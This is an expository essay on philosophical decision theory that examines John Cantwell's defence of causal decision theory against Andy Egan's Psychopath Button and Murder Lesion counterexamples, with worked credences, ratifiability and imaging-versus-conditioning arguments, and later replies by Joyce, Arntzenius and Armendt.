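# John Cantwell's Reply to Andy Egan's Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory

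## Causal decision theory and Egan's objection

John Cantwell's "On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory" (*Synthese*, 2010) defends causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the option with the best expected causal effects. It responds to Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005), which the *Philosophical Review* published in its final form in 2007. Egan describes choices in which CDT seems to recommend an act that the agent should expect to end in disaster. In the best-known case, a man can press a button that kills every psychopath, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press it. Cantwell answers that Egan judges CDT by a description of the situation that is inconsistent with the one CDT evaluates.

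Decision theorists describe an agent using credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and utilities, which measure how much the agent values each outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In most everyday choices, it does not matter which probabilities serve as weights, but it does when an act is a symptom of something it does not cause. In those cases, causal decision theory (CDT) disagrees with evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that one should choose the option whose performance would be the best news about the outcome.

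### Newcomb's problem and the two formulas

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing £1,000. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. She put £1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

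Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* considers an agent who is 95 per cent confident that the prediction matches the choice, whichever choice it is, and who values money in proportion to its amount. According to EDT, taking one box is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 and taking both is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so the agent should take one box. A causal decision theorist objects that the million is already either in the box or not. If the agent's credence that it is there is p, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, which is 1,000 more whatever p is.

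Both calculations fit a common pattern. Let each K be a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what the agent does. David Lewis, whose version of CDT dates from 1981, called these dependency hypotheses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets his formula beside several rivals. Let Cr(K) be the agent's credence in K, and u(A,K) the utility of doing act A if K is true. Then CDT ranks options by U and EDT ranks them by V:

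U(A) = Σ Cr(K) · u(A,K)

V(A) = Σ Cr(K|A) · u(A,K)

The sums run over all the hypotheses K. The term Cr(K|A) is the credence in K conditional on A, which equals Cr(K and A) divided by Cr(A). An agent arrives at it by conditioning: she rules out the worlds where A is false and scales up the rest in proportion. So V lets the act count as evidence about which causal hypothesis is true, and U does not. (Some causal decision theorists obtain their probabilities by imaging, which moves the credence of each world where the agent does not do A to the most similar world where the agent does.)

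### The Psychopath Button

In Egan's story, Paul has a button that would kill all psychopaths. He would much rather live in a world without them, but he would also much rather live among them than die. He is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Should he press it?

In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Ralph Wedgwood assigns a utility of 10 to Paul pressing the button and surviving, −90 to his pressing it and dying, and 0 to his not pressing it. We can add illustrative credences for Paul before he decides.

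| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul presses | 0.038 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| Paul refrains | 0.012 | 0.948 | 0.960 |
| Total | 0.050 | 0.950 | 1.000 |

Two causal hypotheses matter here. If Paul is a psychopath, pressing would kill him; if he is not, pressing would leave him alive in the world he wants. Pressing has no influence on which he is. His unconditional credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05, so

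U(press) = 0.05 × (−90) + 0.95 × 10 = −4.5 + 9.5 = 5.

Conditional on pressing, that credence is 0.038 / 0.040 = 0.95, so

V(press) = 0.95 × (−90) + 0.05 × 10 = −85.5 + 0.5 = −85.

Refraining scores 0 on both measures. CDT therefore ranks pressing first, and EDT ranks it last by a wide margin.

The figures could differ considerably without changing the verdicts. With these utilities U(press) is 10 − 100p, where p is Paul's credence that he is a psychopath, so CDT favours pressing whenever p is below 0.1. But p cannot be lower than Paul's credence that he is a psychopath and presses, which is 0.95 times his credence that he presses. So CDT can favour pressing only while Paul's credence that he will press is below about 0.105, which means he must be fairly sure that he will not do what the theory recommends. Egan notes a similar constraint in a footnote to a companion case, the Murder Lesion,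 where a would-be assassin suspects that a brain lesion both prompts people to shoot and spoils their aim.

### The argument against CDT

Egan's objection runs as follows.

1. CDT ranks Paul's options by his initial causal views and holds those views fixed for every option.
2. On those views pressing has the higher U, so CDT recommends pressing.
3. It is irrational for Paul to press.
4. The correct theory of rational decision never recommends an irrational act.
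5. Therefore CDT is not the correct theory of rational decision.

Egan's objection rests mostly on the claim that pressing is irrational. He asks readers to set their theories aside, imagine themselves in Paul's place and see whether they would press. He reports that some people have no clear intuition against shooting in the Murder Lesion, but that nearly everyone has the intuition that pressing the button is irrational. He offers no survey, and he does not think he needs agreement on both cases, since one good counterexample is enough to refute a general theory. He also proposes the principle that when there are two options, it is irrational to choose the one that you confidently expect will cause the worse outcome. In a footnote, he restricts this to payoffs like Paul's, because a long shot can be worth taking if the prize is large enough.

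That principle condemns pressing only if the credences that count are the ones Paul would have once he had chosen. Before he chooses, he gives a credence of only 0.05 to the claim that pressing would kill him, so he does not confidently expect it to. He expects to die only on the supposition that he presses, and U leaves that supposition out.

Melissa Fusco's *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* reconstructs the case for thinking that they do count. People normally regard their later credences as better informed than their present ones. Once Paul has acted, he will know what he did, and he can work out now what he would then believe about the button. On this argument, he has no reason to decide using his less informed present credences. Fusco finds the argument intuitively forceful and describes Egan's point as widely accepted. Reed Richter had anticipated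 the examples in the 1980s.

Egan makes the same point with stranger cases. Suppose that a time traveller is convinced that history has a single unalterable line, and wants to save a document that people believe was lost when the library of Alexandria burned. She could smuggle it out beforehand or try to prevent the fire. If she has not decided which to attempt, she may well be confident that, given her equipment and accomplices, she would prevent the fire if she tried. Yet she knows that the fire happened, so she knows that any attempt to prevent it will fail. Or suppose an infallible oracle foretells that a rabid dog will bite you. It is sensible to get vaccinated and wear thick clothes, but hopeless to poison the neighbours' dogs. Egan objects that the unconditional credences in U leave out the very knowledge that makes these plans foolish. Paul's button case is still the better test,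 because it does not involve the puzzles about time and foreknowledge that these cases raise.

### Why Egan does not return to EDT

EDT gives the verdict Egan wants in the button case, since V(press) is −85. Egan still rejects EDT because of an older case called the Smoking Lesion. Susan would like to smoke. She knows that smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that the two are correlated only because a certain condition tends to cause both.

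The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives figures for a case of this kind. Smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility whether or not she gets cancer, and cancer subtracts 10. Her credence in cancer is 0.8 conditional on smoking and 0.2 conditional on abstaining. Then V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so EDT recommends that she abstain. But abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer. She only gives up the benefit of smoking and avoids evidence that she is likely to get cancer. CDT ranks smoking higher by 1 whatever her credence in cancer, and Egan thinks this is the right answer for the right reason. According to Fusco, he also concedes that CDT is right about Newcomb's problem.

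Egan wants a theory on which Susan smokes and Paul refrains, but the obvious way to build one fails. If we keep CDT's causal hypotheses but replace Cr(K) with Cr(K|A), the credence the agent would have after acting, the formula for U becomes the formula for V, and Susan abstains again. Fusco shows that the same thing happens in versions of CDT that use conditionals of the form "if I did A, S would result". On the usual account of such conditionals, in any world where the agent does A, the conditional is true exactly when S is. So the credence in the conditional, given A, equals the credence in S, given A, which is the number EDT already uses. Egan ends his introduction by writing, "I wish that I had another theory to offer in its place."

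The cases may depend on the agent not knowing his own mind. The blog post *Problems for Decision Theories* (2008) makes this point about two examples of its own, in which watching television is a sign either of idiocy or of a condition that makes television harmful. An agent who could inspect the beliefs and desires behind her choice would already have all the evidence that the choice could give her. Likewise, if Paul could inspect the beliefs and desires that lead psychopaths to press, he would know whether he was one before he chose. The post nonetheless holds that a fully general decision theory should cover agents with limited introspection. Wedgwood agrees that such cases are possible, since they require only that Paul could reasonably be confident that he is a psychopath on the assumption that he chooses to press.

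### Ratifiability

Causal decision theorists already had a possible remedy before Egan wrote. It grew out of cases of decision instability, in which deciding on any option gives the agent evidence that another is better. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who introduced the letters U and V, took their example from literature in 1978. A man knows that Death has an appointment with him at midnight. He can spend the night in Damascus or Aleppo, and he will live if he is not where the appointment is. Death is good at predicting where he will be. If he decides on Damascus, he has evidence that Death will look for him there, so Aleppo seems better. If he decides on Aleppo, Damascus seems better for the same reason.

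Richard Jeffrey, himself an evidential decision theorist, proposed that agents should make decisions they can ratify. In the causal version, an option is ratifiable if it still has the highest U once the agent takes into account having decided on it. To test option A, the agent updates her credences on the decision to do A and then compares *every* option by those credences. EDT instead evaluates each option on the supposition that the agent chooses it. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable and taking one is not, since someone who has decided on one box still stands to gain £1,000 from the other. Smoking is the only ratifiable option for Susan. In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that tossing a coin is, if Death cannot predict how it lands.

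If Paul's decision is as good evidence about him as the act would be, the button fares no better than the two cities.

| Paul's state | Credence that he is a psychopath | U(press) | U(refrain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.05 | 5 | 0 |
| Decided to press | 0.95 | −85 | 0 |
| Decided to refrain | 0.0125 | 8.75 | 0 |

Whichever option Paul decides on, he should then wish to take the other. According to Schwarz, the more an agent leans towards one option, the more she should lean towards the other. He adds that a rational follower of CDT could not decide to press, because by then refraining would have a much higher expected utility. Paul's case differs from the Damascus case because the man there has no reason to prefer one city to the other, while Paul risks 90 by pressing and forgoes at most 10 by refraining.

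According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, versions of CDT with a ratification requirement avoid Egan's objection because they take account of what a choice would reveal, but they leave open what to do when no option is ratifiable. Wedgwood thinks this gap is a decisive objection to them. He argues that if a rational choice must be ratifiable, Paul has no rational choice, yet refraining is plainly rational.

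Egan considers a repair called lexical ratificationism, on which an agent never chooses an unratifiable option when a ratifiable one is available, and uses EDT when there is none. Ratifiability takes absolute priority, as the first letter does in alphabetical order, hence "lexical". The rule does well on all the cases so far. Susan smokes and the Newcomb agent takes both boxes, because those options are ratifiable. Paul has no ratifiable option, so he compares V(press) = −85 with V(refrain) = 0 and does not press the button.

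Egan gives up the rule because of an example from the philosopher Anil Gupta, which *Problems for Decision Theories* recounts. Someone can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. People who choose cigars tend to have a medical condition that would make cigarettes better for them and abstaining very harmful. People who choose cigarettes tend to be better off with cigars, and abstaining would again be very harmful. People who choose not to smoke tend to be best off not smoking.

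| Medical condition typical of | Cigars | Cigarettes | Not smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigar smokers | 5 | 10 | −50 |
| Cigarette smokers | 10 | 5 | −50 |
| Non-smokers | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Not smoking is the only ratifiable option, so the rule selects it and never falls back on EDT. But someone torn between cigars and cigarettes may have reason to switch from one to the other, and the only thing that seems certain is that she should not give up both.

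The post's author doubts that this refutes lexical ratificationism. The evidence must come from the final decision rather than an early inclination, since otherwise a person could notice her taste for cigars and buy cigarettes. But then anyone the rule persuades to abstain gains strong evidence, by abstaining, that she is one of the non-smokers, for whom abstaining is best. *Problems for Decision Theories* reports Egan's response that a decision theory should also tell us when other people's choices are open to criticism. A man who has chosen cigars probably has a condition that would have made abstaining dangerous, so it would be bizarre to tell him that he should have abstained. The author replies that in such cases no one can advise another person until that person has decided. This reply saves lexical ratificationism as a guide for the chooser, but Egan also wanted a standard for judging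 the choice.

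## Cantwell's reply, worked through on the Psychopath Button

In *Conditionals in Causal Decision Theory* (2012), Cantwell begins his reply by charging that Egan and CDT evaluate inconsistent descriptions of the situation. Cantwell restates the argument for the Psychopath Button and quotes two remarks in which Egan explains what CDT gets wrong. In one, Egan says the theory endorses a policy of "performing the action which one confidently expects will cause the worse outcome". In the other, he says it takes no account of an agent's confidence that a course of action, "if undertaken", is doomed to fail.

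Does Paul confidently expect pressing to cause the worse outcome? Cantwell reasons that he should expect the opposite:

1. If Paul is not a psychopath, pressing the button will cause the best outcome.
2. Paul thinks it highly likely that he is not a psychopath.
3. So he should think it highly likely that pressing will cause the best outcome, and highly unlikely that it will cause the worse one.

Given the credences above, Paul is 95 per cent sure that pressing would leave him alive in a world without psychopaths. Cantwell thinks the story loses much of its force against CDT once readers take this to be part of it.

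### Two readings of "if I press, I die"

Egan can get the opposite figure from the same credences because "if I press, I die" has two readings. Paul has a credence of 0.05 in it as a claim about what the button would do to him as things stand. His credence that he will die if he does in fact press is 0.95.

Paul can have both numbers without contradicting himself, because they come from one coherent set of credences. A contradiction arises only if 0.95 is taken to be Paul's credence in the causal claim. Egan's remark about what the agent "confidently expects" encourages that mistake, but his other remark avoids it because the words "if undertaken" make the confidence conditional on the act. On that reading, Egan and defenders of CDT describe Paul in the same way and disagree only about which number should guide him. Cantwell's charge of inconsistency therefore succeeds against one of Egan's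 formulations but does not settle the main disagreement.

Egan wants agents to use the same credence that EDT uses, so Fusco suggests that Egan's argument may be a disguised version of an appeal that causal decision theorists had already learned to reject in Newcomb's problem. But Egan agrees with them about Newcomb's problem. He thinks the button is different, and assuming that both cases must have the same answer begs the question against him.

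The argument does raise a fair doubt about the intuition Egan relies on. *Egan and Agents*, a defence of a modified EDT, reports informal polls in which philosophers with no training in decision theory strongly supported Egan's verdict. But Egan tells his readers that only a psychopath would press the button, and leaves them to work out that Paul is nearly certain it would do him no harm. Some may conclude that the button would kill him. A better poll would state both facts and then ask what Paul should do.

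### How the later paper changes the argument

The 2012 paper gives a theory of "if" on which the answer depends on whether Paul's future is open. Cantwell distinguishes live possibilities, which can still come about, from dead ones, which once could have but no longer can. "If Oswald didn't murder Kennedy, someone else did" is about the actual past, in which somebody shot Kennedy, whereas "If Oswald hadn't murdered Kennedy, someone else would have" is about possibilities that were live before the shooting. Cantwell thinks only live possibilities matter for deciding what to do, so he builds CDT on "if I do" conditionals instead of the "if I were to do" conditionals that Gibbard and Harper used. Their form allows thoughts such as "if I were to take both boxes, the predictor might have foreseen it", which have caused much confusion about Newcomb's problem.

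Cantwell's rule evaluates "if A, then B" at a history, meaning one complete course that the world might take. If A is true in that history, the conditional has the same truth value as B there. If A is false, the conditional has the truth value that B has in a selected live history where A is true. If there is no such history, the conditional has no truth value. The credence in a conditional is the credence that it is true divided by the credence that it has a truth value.

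Consider the conditional "if I press, I survive" in two cases. In the first, Paul thinks he could go either way until the last moment. In the second, he thinks his choice is already determined and he just doesn't know what it will be.

| Paul's history | Credence | If his choice is open | If his choice is determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopath, presses | 0.038 | False | False |
| Psychopath, refrains | 0.012 | False | No truth value |
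| Not a psychopath, presses | 0.002 | True | True |
| Not a psychopath, refrains | 0.948 | True | No truth value |

With an open choice, the conditional has a truth value in every row, and Paul's credence in it is 0.002 + 0.948 = 0.95. The expected utility of pressing is 5, so he should press. With a determined choice, only the two pressing rows count. His credence falls to 0.002 / 0.040 = 0.05 and the expected utility of pressing is −85, so he should refrain. Cantwell concludes that Egan's brief description omits information needed to apply the theory. If we add that Paul is confident of a good outcome if he presses, we select the open version, and the theory implies that he should press. If we leave that out, as Egan's comments suggest we should, the theory implies that he should refrain, which is Egan's own verdict.

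Cantwell presents this as the same contention as in 2010, but it weakens the original argument. That argument needed the premise that if Paul is not a psychopath, pressing will cause the best outcome. When the choice is determined, the premise fails in the most probable history, where Paul is not a psychopath and doesn't press, because the conditional about pressing is neither true nor false there. So a Paul who believes his choice is determined can be confident both that he is not a psychopath and that he will die if he presses, much as Egan describes him.

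Cantwell also applies the new theory to Newcomb's problem, where it likewise recommends taking both boxes if the choice is open and one if it is determined. The verdict on the Smoking Lesion must also depend on whether the choice is open, because the theory uses the same conditional credences as EDT when the choice is determined, so Susan should then abstain. The theory therefore recommends both smoking and pressing the button to someone who believes in an open future, and neither to a determinist. Egan wanted a theory that recommends smoking but not pressing, and this one gives that combination to neither person. Most causal decision theorists would be unhappy too, because they recommend taking both boxes even to determinists.

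### Deciding to press, and then pressing

In his 2010 paper, Cantwell concedes that the charge of inconsistency does not resolve every difficulty, since the case still shows that CDT can recommend an unratifiable act. He locates the problem in the dynamics of intentions. To decide is to form an intention, and an intention is supposed to settle what one will do. But once Paul has decided to press and conditioned on that decision, pressing looks disastrous to him, which gives him an excellent reason to abandon the decision CDT recommended.

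Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, finds a problem even before Paul decides. If pressing is the rational choice and Paul knows he is rational, then he knows that he will press, and he can't be confident that he is not a psychopath. It seems that he could start with a credence of 0.05 only if he believed himself to be irrational, and Schwarz doubts that the norms of ideal rationality apply to such an agent in any straightforward way. Cantwell also alleges an inconsistency, but the one Schwarz describes is between Paul's low credence and his knowledge that he will do whatever CDT recommends.

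One can avoid both problems by making Paul a worse judge of himself. A note in *Egan and Agents* takes Egan to mean that Paul's credence stays low until he learns that he has actually pushed the button. It cites Lewis, who held that dithery or self-deceptive people can't learn as much about themselves by imagining a choice as by making it. If Paul is like that, he learns nothing new from his decision. He decides to press, still thinks pressing best, and presses. This removes the problem about intentions, but Egan's objection is as strong as ever, because Paul gets his evidence too late to use it.

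To handle the case where Paul does learn from his decisions, Cantwell proposes that decision theory is a theory of rational decision making, not of rational acts. The distinction matters because a decision can have effects of its own. Suppose an engineer disconnects the button just after Paul has decided to press it. Nobody dies, because the deaths depended on the act, but Paul still learns as much about himself as he would have if the button had worked. Cantwell calls such changes of belief epistemic side-effects of the decision, and stresses that they need not come about through the act.

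Cantwell cites Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), which shows that the value of a decision can differ greatly from the value of the act decided on. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it, and the money would be in your account hours before you were due to. Deciding to drink is therefore worth a million dollars, although drinking would only make you ill. But you know in advance that you will have no reason to drink the toxin when the time comes, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

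Paul is in a similar position. If he decides to press, he loses his reason for pressing, and if he can foresee this, he may be unable to form the intention. But the billionaire pays for an intention whether or not an act follows, while all Paul gets from deciding to press is evidence that he is a psychopath.

Cantwell's proposal removes an apparent contradiction. CDT can consistently favour pressing at one moment and refraining at the next, because Paul is making two decisions on different evidence. But the proposal does little to help him settle the matter, because deciding to refrain would still give him a reason to switch back to pressing.

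Egan can also respond to the proposal by restating his argument to say that CDT recommends *deciding* to press, and that this decision is irrational. Most people who find the act irrational will say the same of the decision, because people usually do what they have decided to do. The restated premise is weaker if Paul can count on changing his mind before he reaches the button, since the decision will then not kill him. But in that case the objection fails only because Paul will not carry out the decision CDT recommends.

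### Imaging on one's own decision

The last part of Cantwell's reply concerns an agent who does carry it out. He argues that in some cases people can bring themselves to perform the best act only if they update by imaging instead of conditioning, and that this gives them a pragmatic reason to do so. Paul's four credences show how this could work.

| | Before | After conditioning on pressing | After imaging on pressing |
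|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopath, presses | 0.038 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Psychopath, refrains | 0.012 | 0 | 0 |
| Not a psychopath, presses | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Not a psychopath, refrains | 0.948 | 0 | 0 |
| U(press) | 5 | −85 | 5 |

To condition on pressing, Paul deletes the two rows in which he refrains and multiplies the credences in the others by 25 so that they add up to 1. To image on pressing, he instead moves the credence in each refraining row to the most similar possibility in which he presses. His character does not depend on whether he presses, so it is the same in that possibility. He therefore moves the 0.012 to pressing as a psychopath and the 0.948 to pressing as a non-psychopath, and his credence that he is a psychopath stays at 0.05.

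If Paul also images on his decision, pressing is ratifiable. After deciding to press, he still values pressing at 5 and refraining at 0, so he can go through with it instead of switching endlessly. Refraining is not ratifiable, because if he decides to refrain and images on that decision, his credence is again 0.05 and pressing still looks better.

Lewis accused non-causal decision theory of an ostrich's policy of managing the news, since its followers avoid acts that would bring bad news even when avoiding them changes nothing. *Egan and Agents* turns this charge around, arguing that Paul would be the ostrich if he ignored the news that pressing brings, because that news is about what pressing will do to him. On this view, agents should judge the causal outcome of an act by the best evidence available, including evidence that comes from the act itself.

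Defenders of imaging can answer that deciding differs from finding out. In later work, Fusco contrasts learning that one has a Rolex with acquiring one. Someone who learns that she owns a Rolex should think it more likely that she is rich, whereas someone who gets one instead of a cheaper Timex makes herself poorer. Conditioning suits the first case and imaging the second. Listwa (2018), in *The faulty signal problem*, likewise holds that conditioning treats the agent as a producer of evidence, whereas imaging fits the kind of supposing that deliberation requires.

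These are good reasons to use imaging when comparing options in advance. But Cantwell also needs Paul to actually hold the credence of 0.05 about himself after he has decided. A decision is an act, but the person who makes it can also learn from it. A woman who buys a Rolex without a second thought has less money than before, but she may also have discovered that she has money to spare.

Fusco notes that a Dutch book argument supports conditioning by showing that people who plan to update in some other way will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose Paul plans to update by imaging, and a ticket pays £100 if he is a psychopath, with the seller refunding the price if he does not decide to press. Beforehand, Paul regards £95 as a fair price, because his credence that he is a psychopath, given that he decides to press, is 0.95. Once he has decided to press and updated by imaging,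 he regards £5 as a fair price. So he will buy the ticket at £95 and sell it at £5, losing £90 whether or not he is a psychopath. If he never decides to press, he gets his money back, but a small side bet on the decision can make him lose in that case too.

Cantwell's own later theory creates another difficulty. He proves that imaging and conditioning agree about settled matters, such as past events. If Paul decides to press, forgets, and then finds the decision recorded in his diary, both methods imply that he should be 95 per cent confident that he is a psychopath. If he had remembered the decision, the pragmatic argument would have left him at 5 per cent. It is hard to see why he should learn so much more from reading about the decision than from remembering it.

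One might reply that conditioning is not the right rule for everything. Fusco gives the example of learning that something *might* be true, which requires giving it some credence but cannot work by conditioning. She suspects that claims about what chances an act would produce are similar. But Paul's decision is an ordinary event, and his question is whether he is a psychopath. An exception for him would need a justification other than that it lets him follow CDT. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern proposes a new updating procedure for causal decision theorists to use when agents have evidence about the outcomes of their choices, but accepts that the procedure is principled only if a further condition holds.

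The pragmatic argument does not supply such a justification if "the best act" means the act with the highest U on Paul's initial credences, because Egan disputes that this act is best. Someone who thinks refraining is best could argue in the same way that Paul should update by conditioning, because that stops him from pressing. The argument is not circular if it is taken as advice to people who already accept CDT on how to stick to the choice they think right.

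One might also try to defend imaging by its results, in terms that Egan would accept. Suppose there are a thousand Pauls, each with a button in his own world, whose characters and choices match the credences above. Fifty are psychopaths. If the Pauls choose without advice, 40 press and 38 of those die, so the average result for those who press is −85. If all thousand adopt imaging and press, 50 die and 950 get the world they wanted, for an average of 5, compared with 0 if all had refrained. Imaging does better here, but only because ordinary people press as readily as psychopaths, so pressing is no longer a sign of psychopathy. If mainly psychopaths would have the nerve to follow imaging and press, the Pauls who take Cantwell's advice are much like the original 40, and nearly all of them die.

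## Later defences using the Murder Lesion and the Blade Runner's Button

Cantwell accepts that CDT can recommend pressing the button, and tries to show how Paul could go through with it. Other defenders of CDT deny that a rational follower of the theory has to press the button. They argue mainly from Egan's Murder Lesion case and a retelling of the button story with androids.

### Thinking through the Murder Lesion

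In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2011) assigns probabilities and utilities to the Murder Lesion. You have a gun aimed at a despot called Alfred, and you care only about whether shooting will leave your fellow citizens better off. One person in five has a brain lesion that strengthens their nerve but makes their hands tremble. Of those with the lesion, 80 per cent shoot and always miss. Of those without it, only 10 per cent shoot, and they always hit. Killing Alfred is worth 10, not shooting is worth 0, and missing is worth −30 because he then punishes the country.

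| | Lesion | No lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| You shoot | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| You refrain | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

(Joyce's own list attaches the label "shoot, no lesion" to the 0.04 as well as the 0.08, which is a slip.)

Your credence in the lesion is 0.2, so U(shoot) = 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, which is higher than U(refrain). But your credence in the lesion given that you shoot is 0.16 / 0.24, or two thirds, so V(shoot) is about −16.7. So far the case has the same structure as Paul's, with less extreme numbers.

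Joyce accepts the figure of 2 but denies that CDT lets you act on it. He compares you to a blackjack player who has not yet looked at her face-down card. She can work out the odds without it, and on those odds she should ask for another card, but it would be foolish to do so when she can freely look at the card first. He therefore adds a principle called Full Information, under which you should act on your expected utilities only if they are based on all the freely available evidence about what your acts are likely to cause.

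In the Murder Lesion, you have overlooked the 2 itself as evidence. If you think you are free to do what seems best, noticing that shooting seems best should make you more confident that you will shoot. Since most people who shoot have the lesion, it should also make you more confident that you have it.

The argument depends on that last link. Suppose instead that a chance device in your brain produces the lesion 20 per cent of the time at the moment of choice, whatever you prefer. Your preference for shooting is then no evidence about your aim. Joyce says that CDT does recommend shooting in this version and is right to do so, because shooting is a good bet.

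In the original version your credences have to change, and Joyce tracks the changes with a model of deliberation from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. You calculate the utilities, raise your credence that you will do whatever looks better than your current prospects, adjust your other credences to match, and repeat. One of Skyrms's rules replaces your credence p that you will shoot with p(U + 30) / (pU + 30), where U is the current value of U(shoot). If your credence in the lesion given each act stays the same, the rule gives these results.

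| | Credence that you will shoot | Credence in the lesion | U(shoot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.240 | 0.200 | 2.00 |
| After one round | 0.252 | 0.207 | 1.71 |
| After two rounds | 0.263 | 0.214 | 1.45 |
| At rest | 0.321 | 0.250 | 0 |

Other rules would take you there at a different speed, but you would stop at the same credence in the lesion. U(shoot) is 10 − 40c, where c is your credence that you have the lesion, and refraining has a utility of 0, so the two are equal only when c is 0.25. At any other value, one act looks better, which gives you new evidence about whether you have the lesion. At 0.25 both acts have a utility of 0, so you get no more evidence, and Joyce concludes that you may shoot, refrain or toss a coin.

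The same reasoning applies to Paul. With the figures used for him earlier, his credences settle at 0.1 that he is a psychopath and about 0.093 that he will press. At that point he may either press or not press. Joyce adds in a footnote that a perfectly rational agent who thought herself free would never have held the starting credences. Schwarz has much the same doubt about Paul's credence of 0.05.

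On this defence, CDT does not *require* shooting or pressing, but it still permits them. Egan's premise was that both acts are irrational, and a theory that permits an irrational act is wrong. Shooting also remains a bad sign after deliberation. At the resting point, your credence that you have the lesion given that you shoot is still two thirds, so if you shoot, you will expect to have missed.

Joyce accepts this consequence even where shooting would leave you more than 99.9 per cent sure that you have the lesion. He thinks we should give up the intuition against shooting, since psychologists have found that many stable and widely shared intuitions about choice are mistaken. Refraining looks like the status quo, which people are biased towards. He suggests changing the story so that Alfred is on his way to murder ten innocent people, which lowers every payoff by 10 without changing the differences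 between them. He says some people are then uncomfortable about refraining. But the new story also adds ten victims whom you could save, and their plight might move even readers with no bias towards the status quo.

He has another explanation for the extreme cases. When nearly everyone with the lesion shoots and nearly everyone without it refrains, readers may picture the lesion as determining whether you shoot, and then it is unclear whether you have a decision to make. This comes close to Cantwell's 2012 distinction between open and determined choices, but on Cantwell's later theory, even a determined agent should refrain.

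### Should foreseeable regret count?

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, had already applied Skyrms's model to Egan's button, for a different reason. His agent, Johnny, is in Paul's position with slightly different numbers. Arntzenius has no strong intuition about whether Johnny should push. It bothers him that Johnny will regret either decision as soon as he has made it, and can foresee this. He proposes a maxim, named after Edith Piaf, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions.

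To support the maxim, Arntzenius imagines a friend who shares your beliefs and values but has learned something more. The friend can't tell you what she learned, but she can advise you what to do. Surely you should take her advice, and your better-informed future self is such a friend. Arntzenius doesn't turn to EDT, because he thinks it violates a version of the same maxim in Newcomb's problem. Someone who has typed in a request for one box and then sees inside both will wish she had asked for both, whatever they contain.

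Arntzenius responds that decision theory assesses the credences people have about their own acts when they finish deliberating. Johnny is rational if his own rules give him no reason to change those credences. Arntzenius admits that this is "odd, to say the least", since the theory no longer specifies which act is rational.

Joyce agrees about the resting point but rejects the maxim. He argues that foreseen regret matters when it changes what you now expect an act to cause. If an expert warns you that you will regret eating a certain chilli pepper, you learn that the pepper is painfully hot, which makes eating it look worse. At the resting point in the Murder Lesion, you have already allowed for everything you could learn from your regret. You know you will regret shooting, but you think there is only a 25 per cent chance that you have the lesion and the regret is warranted. Regret about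 refraining has a 75 per cent chance of being warranted. A mistaken shot loses you 30 and a missed opportunity loses you 10, so the expected losses are equal (0.25 × 30 = 0.75 × 10 = 7.5).

Egan would reject the 25 per cent and say that the relevant probability is that of having the lesion *if you shoot*, which is two thirds. So deliberation does not settle which credence should guide the agent, and it gives neither side a new reason for its view.

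Joyce's view does handle the example from Gupta that led Egan to give up lexical ratificationism. For someone torn equally between cigars and cigarettes, the payoffs given earlier yield a U of 7.5 for each and −50 for not smoking. Joyce holds that ratifiability matters only insofar as it is reflected in those values, so this person has no reason to give up both.

Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, thinks CDT needs no rule about where deliberation must end. At each moment the theory endorses whichever act has the highest U on the agent's current credences. In the Murder Lesion, it endorses shooting if the agent stops deliberating at the start, and refraining if the agent stops once convinced that they have the lesion. According to Armendt, Egan takes advice that was right for the initial credences and applies it to the later ones. He suspects that the intuition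 against shooting comes from readers stopping after one step of deliberation, when a further step would make shooting attractive again.

This has the advantage of covering people who have no time to think. Deliberation usually takes time or effort, and Full Information gives no guidance when it does. Armendt's practical advice to anyone who recognises such a case is simply to pick. But the verdict for an agent who has to act at once, on the initial credences, is still the one Egan attacked. Armendt thinks that verdict is correct for those credences, which puts him nearer to Cantwell than to Joyce on this point.

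Neither Arntzenius nor Joyce explains how the agent gets from the resting point to an act. Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that settling on a mixture, such as "press with probability p", does not help. Arntzenius treats the value of a mixture as the average of the values of the acts in it, which works only if the outcome of the mixing is independent of the state of the world. Plommer compares the mixture to a bet in which a coin-flip seems to decide whether you back cats or dogs, but the "coin" is the species of the brother of the animal you are betting on. If Paul leaves it to his own inner randomness whether he presses, then when he presses, he is usually a psychopath. If the chance that he is a psychopath, given that he presses, is 95 per cent, and the payoffs are Johnny's −100 and 10, the mixture is worth −94.5p, while at the resting point refraining is worth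 0, so Paul will regret the mixture too.

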